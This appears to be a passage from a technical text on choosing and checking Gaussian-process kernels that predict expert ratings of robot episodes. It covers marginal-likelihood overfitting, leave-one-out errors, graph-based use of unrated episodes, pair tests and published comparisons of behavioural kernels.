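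For example, suppose an expert rates twenty episodes by tossing a coin, +1 for heads and −1 for tails. A flexible network can give all the heads episodes one vector and all the tails episodes its opposite. With β = 0.25, the log marginal likelihood is then −7.2, compared with −28.6 for a kernel that treats all the episodes as unrelated, so it favours the network's kernel by about two billion to one. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because the network's kernel allows almost no variety in the ratings and its determinant is therefore tiny. The second term adds 11.7 for this kernel and subtracts 2.2 for the other. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) describes the same combination of overfitting and apparently low complexity. If a new episode's vector matches one of the two groups, the model predicts ±0.99 with a standard deviation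 of 0.11, but it gets the sign right only half the time.

Wilson, Hu and Salakhutdinov (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, dispute the part of this explanation that concerns a covariance whose overall scale is free. (This is not the Wilson of the behaviour-based kernel.) If A = sC, where s is the scale, the best scale is s = yᵀC⁻¹y/n, and the data-fit term then equals −n/2 whatever C is. Only the penalty still varies with the network's parameters, but it contains log s, which depends on yᵀC⁻¹y, so data fit still matters. The coin tosses are consistent with both arguments. The ratings determine which episodes the network groups together, but nothing in the formula discourages the grouping.

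The reply also lists other ways to estimate such a kernel, including training the network first and then freezing it, which suits a model with few ratings. Ober and colleagues recommend a fully Bayesian treatment, which averages over possible parameter values instead of choosing the best ones. Kernels without a network also have settings that can overfit. For signature kernels, *Learning to Forget* (2024) reports that stopping at a carefully chosen level often works better than using all levels.

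### Leaving out one rating at a time

A second check predicts each rating from all the others. This seems to require n separate models, but one matrix inverse is enough. Let P = A⁻¹. As a function of yᵢ alone, the log density of the ratings is −½Pᵢᵢyᵢ² − yᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Pᵢⱼyⱼ plus a constant, which is a Gaussian with

mean μ₋ᵢ = yᵢ − [Py]ᵢ/Pᵢᵢ

variance σ²₋ᵢ = 1/Pᵢᵢ.

This variance includes the noise β, so the standardised error is zᵢ = (yᵢ − μ₋ᵢ)/σ₋ᵢ = [Py]ᵢ/√Pᵢᵢ. The two loops have standardised errors of +2.7 and −2.7 under the corner-visit kernel, and +0.7 and −0.7 under the signature kernel.

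Williams notes that the marginal likelihood is the probability of the data if the model's assumptions hold, while leave-one-out predictions estimate accuracy whether or not the assumptions hold. Leave-one-out predictions should therefore be more robust when the kernel is wrong, but they are a noisier guide when there are few data. Sundararajan and Keerthi, in *Predictive Approaches For Choosing Hyperparameters in Gaussian Processes*, compared both ways of setting kernel parameters on simulated measurements of an electrical circuit. The table gives the error in one predicted quantity, the phase, as a share of its variance.

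| Criterion | 50 data points | 200 data points |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Marginal likelihood with a prior on the parameters | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Leave-one-out probability | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Leave-one-out squared error | 0.42 | 0.13 |

With fifty ratings, a designer would do better to fit the parameters by marginal likelihood with a prior and use the leave-one-out errors as a check.

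#### What twenty ratings can show

If the model is right, each standardised error follows a standard Gaussian, so about one in twenty should lie outside ±2. With twenty episodes, at most two errors will lie outside that range in 94 per cent of cases. If the model is overconfident and the true errors are 1.5 times as large as it predicts, this still happens in about 27 per cent of cases, so the check often misses a serious fault. Accuracy is also hard to measure with so few episodes. If the predicted and actual ratings of twenty episodes have a correlation of 0.5, the 95 per cent interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.77.

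These figures treat the errors as independent, but leave-one-out errors aren't, because the predictions share ratings. If the model is right, the errors from predicting each rating using only earlier ones are independent, but the early predictions are based on few ratings.

The pattern of the errors can be more informative than their size. If later episodes are mostly rated lower than predicted, the rater may have become stricter. A correlation near −1 between predicted and actual ratings usually means that the kernel is uninformative, not that it has the similarities backwards. If all episodes are equally similar, the model predicts each rating from the average of the others, and that average is lowest when the omitted rating is highest.

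Near-duplicate episodes make the leave-one-out check too optimistic. If the robot produced ten almost identical grasps in one batch, leaving out one of them tests very little. The designer can instead leave out the whole batch B. The errors are then (P_BB)⁻¹[Py]_B, where P_BB is the block of P for that batch.

### Using the unrated episodes

A robot may have thousands of unrated episodes, but with a fixed kernel they do not change the posterior, because the prediction formulas contain only the rated episodes and the one to be predicted. Unrated episodes can help only if they are used to change the kernel or to supply other numbers for the prediction.

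The simplest use of unrated episodes is to help set a length scale, which can be the median distance between all recorded episodes, so that the ratings don't have to determine it. Unrated episodes also provide an average to subtract from the features. If two grasps have the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.98, because both vectors mostly describe the same table and camera. After subtracting the average (10, 0), the similarity is −1.

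Every episode may also come with a score that is easy to obtain but unreliable, such as a measured return. Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021) used scores like this for policies in *Active Offline Policy Selection*. They wanted to find the best of up to 200 trained policies with few test runs, and they already had an estimate of each policy's return from old data. Their Gaussian process treats each estimate as an extra observation of the true return, with its own noise variance. Without the estimates, they had to run five random policies before fitting the kernel's parameters, and they needed a prior to stop the variances from shrinking towards zero. The estimates removed the need for both and helped the search find better policies. However, some methods produced estimates so poor that ignoring them could have been better.

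Unrated episodes can also reshape the kernel. Sindhwani, Niyogi and Belkin proposed a way to do this in 2005. Connect each episode, rated or not, to its nearest neighbours, with weights Wᵢⱼ for the connections. The penalty

fᵀLf = ½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)²

is small when neighbours have similar ratings, and L is the graph Laplacian. Multiplying the Gaussian-process prior by exp(−½γ fᵀLf) gives a new Gaussian process with the kernel

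k̃(τ, τ′) = k(τ, τ′) − k_τᵀ(I + γLK)⁻¹γL k_τ′,

where K contains the original kernel values for all episodes in the graph, k_τ contains those between τ and the graph, and γ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. This is a posterior covariance, so it is a valid kernel.

Suppose the original kernel is 1 between each episode and itself and 0 between different episodes, and that an unrated episode B is a neighbour of both A and C, with weights of 1. The new similarity between A and C is then 0.20 for γ = 1 and 0.76 for γ = 10. Without B it would be 0. A rating of A therefore affects the prediction for C because the robot has produced an episode between them.

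This helps if ratings change gradually along such chains, but does harm if they change abruptly, as when a series of slightly looser grasps ends with the robot dropping the box. The graph also inherits the original kernel's weaknesses, since two loops with identical features become close neighbours. Each new batch of episodes changes the graph, so predictions for old episodes can shift even without new ratings.

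### A list of pairs

Neither the variance nor a large supply of unrated episodes can reveal a difference that the kernel ignores. A direct test is to list pairs of episodes that the rater would score differently and compute the prior standard deviation of the difference between their ratings,

√(k(τ, τ) + k(τ′, τ′) − 2k(τ, τ′)).

The rater scored the left loop 9 and the right loop 2 on the ten-point scale, a gap of 7 points. With a prior variance of 4, the prior standard deviation of this gap is 0 under the corner-visit kernel, which rules out any difference in reward. It is 2.4 under the string kernel and 3.3 under the level-two signature kernel, so the observed gap is 2.9 and 2.1 standard deviations respectively. Even 2.1 is rather high, so a prior variance of 4 is probably too small for this rater.

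If a kernel takes only the recording as input, the pairs can include an episode and an edited copy, even a physically impossible one. The designer can reverse a recording, swap its halves, cut off the last second or insert a detour that returns along the same line. A kernel on visited places doesn't distinguish a recording from its reversal, one that also counts moves barely distinguishes it from the copy with swapped halves, and a signature kernel without a clock doesn't distinguish it from the copy with the detour.

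A second list should contain pairs that the expert would score the same, such as a run with and without a pause or the same grasp under different lighting. If the kernel gives these a low similarity, the expert will have to rate both versions. Both lists cover only differences that someone thought of. Watching the pairs of recorded episodes with the highest similarity may reveal others and requires no ratings.

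### Comparisons in published experiments

Most published comparisons test a kernel on behaviour against a kernel on a controller's parameters, using a Gaussian process to predict a measured score. The behavioural kernel usually does better, as it did for the walking robots of Antonova and colleagues. Stork, Zaefferer and Bartz-Beielstein found the same for neural networks improved by mutation and selection in *Improving NeuroEvolution Efficiency by Surrogate Model-based Optimization with Phenotypic Distance Kernels* (2019). An earlier related paper, *Distance-based Kernels for Surrogate Model-based Neuroevolution* (2018), defines the distances. One compares two networks' weights, inputs, active nodes and transfer functions, while the behavioural one compares their outputs on a fixed set of data. *Prediction of neural network performance by phenotypic modeling* (2019) cites two earlier studies,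 on job scheduling and on fitting formulas to data, in which behavioural distances also gave better results.

Konyushkova and colleagues tested a behavioural kernel on simulated robots and Atari games. The kernel is k = σ² exp(−d̄/ℓ), where d̄ is the average distance between the actions that two policies choose in 1,000 recorded states. In 11 of 12 settings, it clearly beat a model that treated the policies as unrelated, and in the other they were about equal.

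Rinder's thesis is the main exception. It covers cart-pole, Acrobot and Mountain Car, but it tested the behaviour-based kernel only on cart-pole. On the other two tasks, Rinder used a local search that needs the covariance between policies that have never run, which that kernel can't provide. The results there therefore concern only his own kernel, which compares intended actions in recorded states. On Acrobot it started worse than the standard kernels and caught up towards the end. On Mountain Car it did much worse, but no kernel solved the task. The car learned to stand still because every action reduced the reward, and it scored about 0, while a successful run would score around 90. Fitting the kernel parameters kept failing on this task, so he set them all to 1. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers*, by contrast, reports that the behaviour-based kernel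 needed fewer than 20 episodes on average on these three kinds of task. Rinder also found that changing the noise level alone could have a huge effect on cart-pole results, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results comes from the kernels and how much from the settings.

Direct comparisons between kernels on whole trajectories are rarer. The signature kernel did better than the global alignment kernel at choosing robot demonstrations in the experiment described earlier, but that experiment used no ratings. Konyushkova and colleagues describe a procedure that would also work with ratings. They split policies with known returns into a training set and a test set, predicted the test returns with each candidate kernel, and kept the kernel with the highest likelihood and the lowest squared error. Joining the actions from all states into one long vector did badly, because distances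 in so many dimensions were not very informative. A kernel that allows abrupt changes did slightly better than smoother ones. They chose the kernel on three tasks and used it on the others, so the tasks they reported on had little influence on the choice. A designer could choose a kernel on one task with plenty of ratings and keep it for the next.
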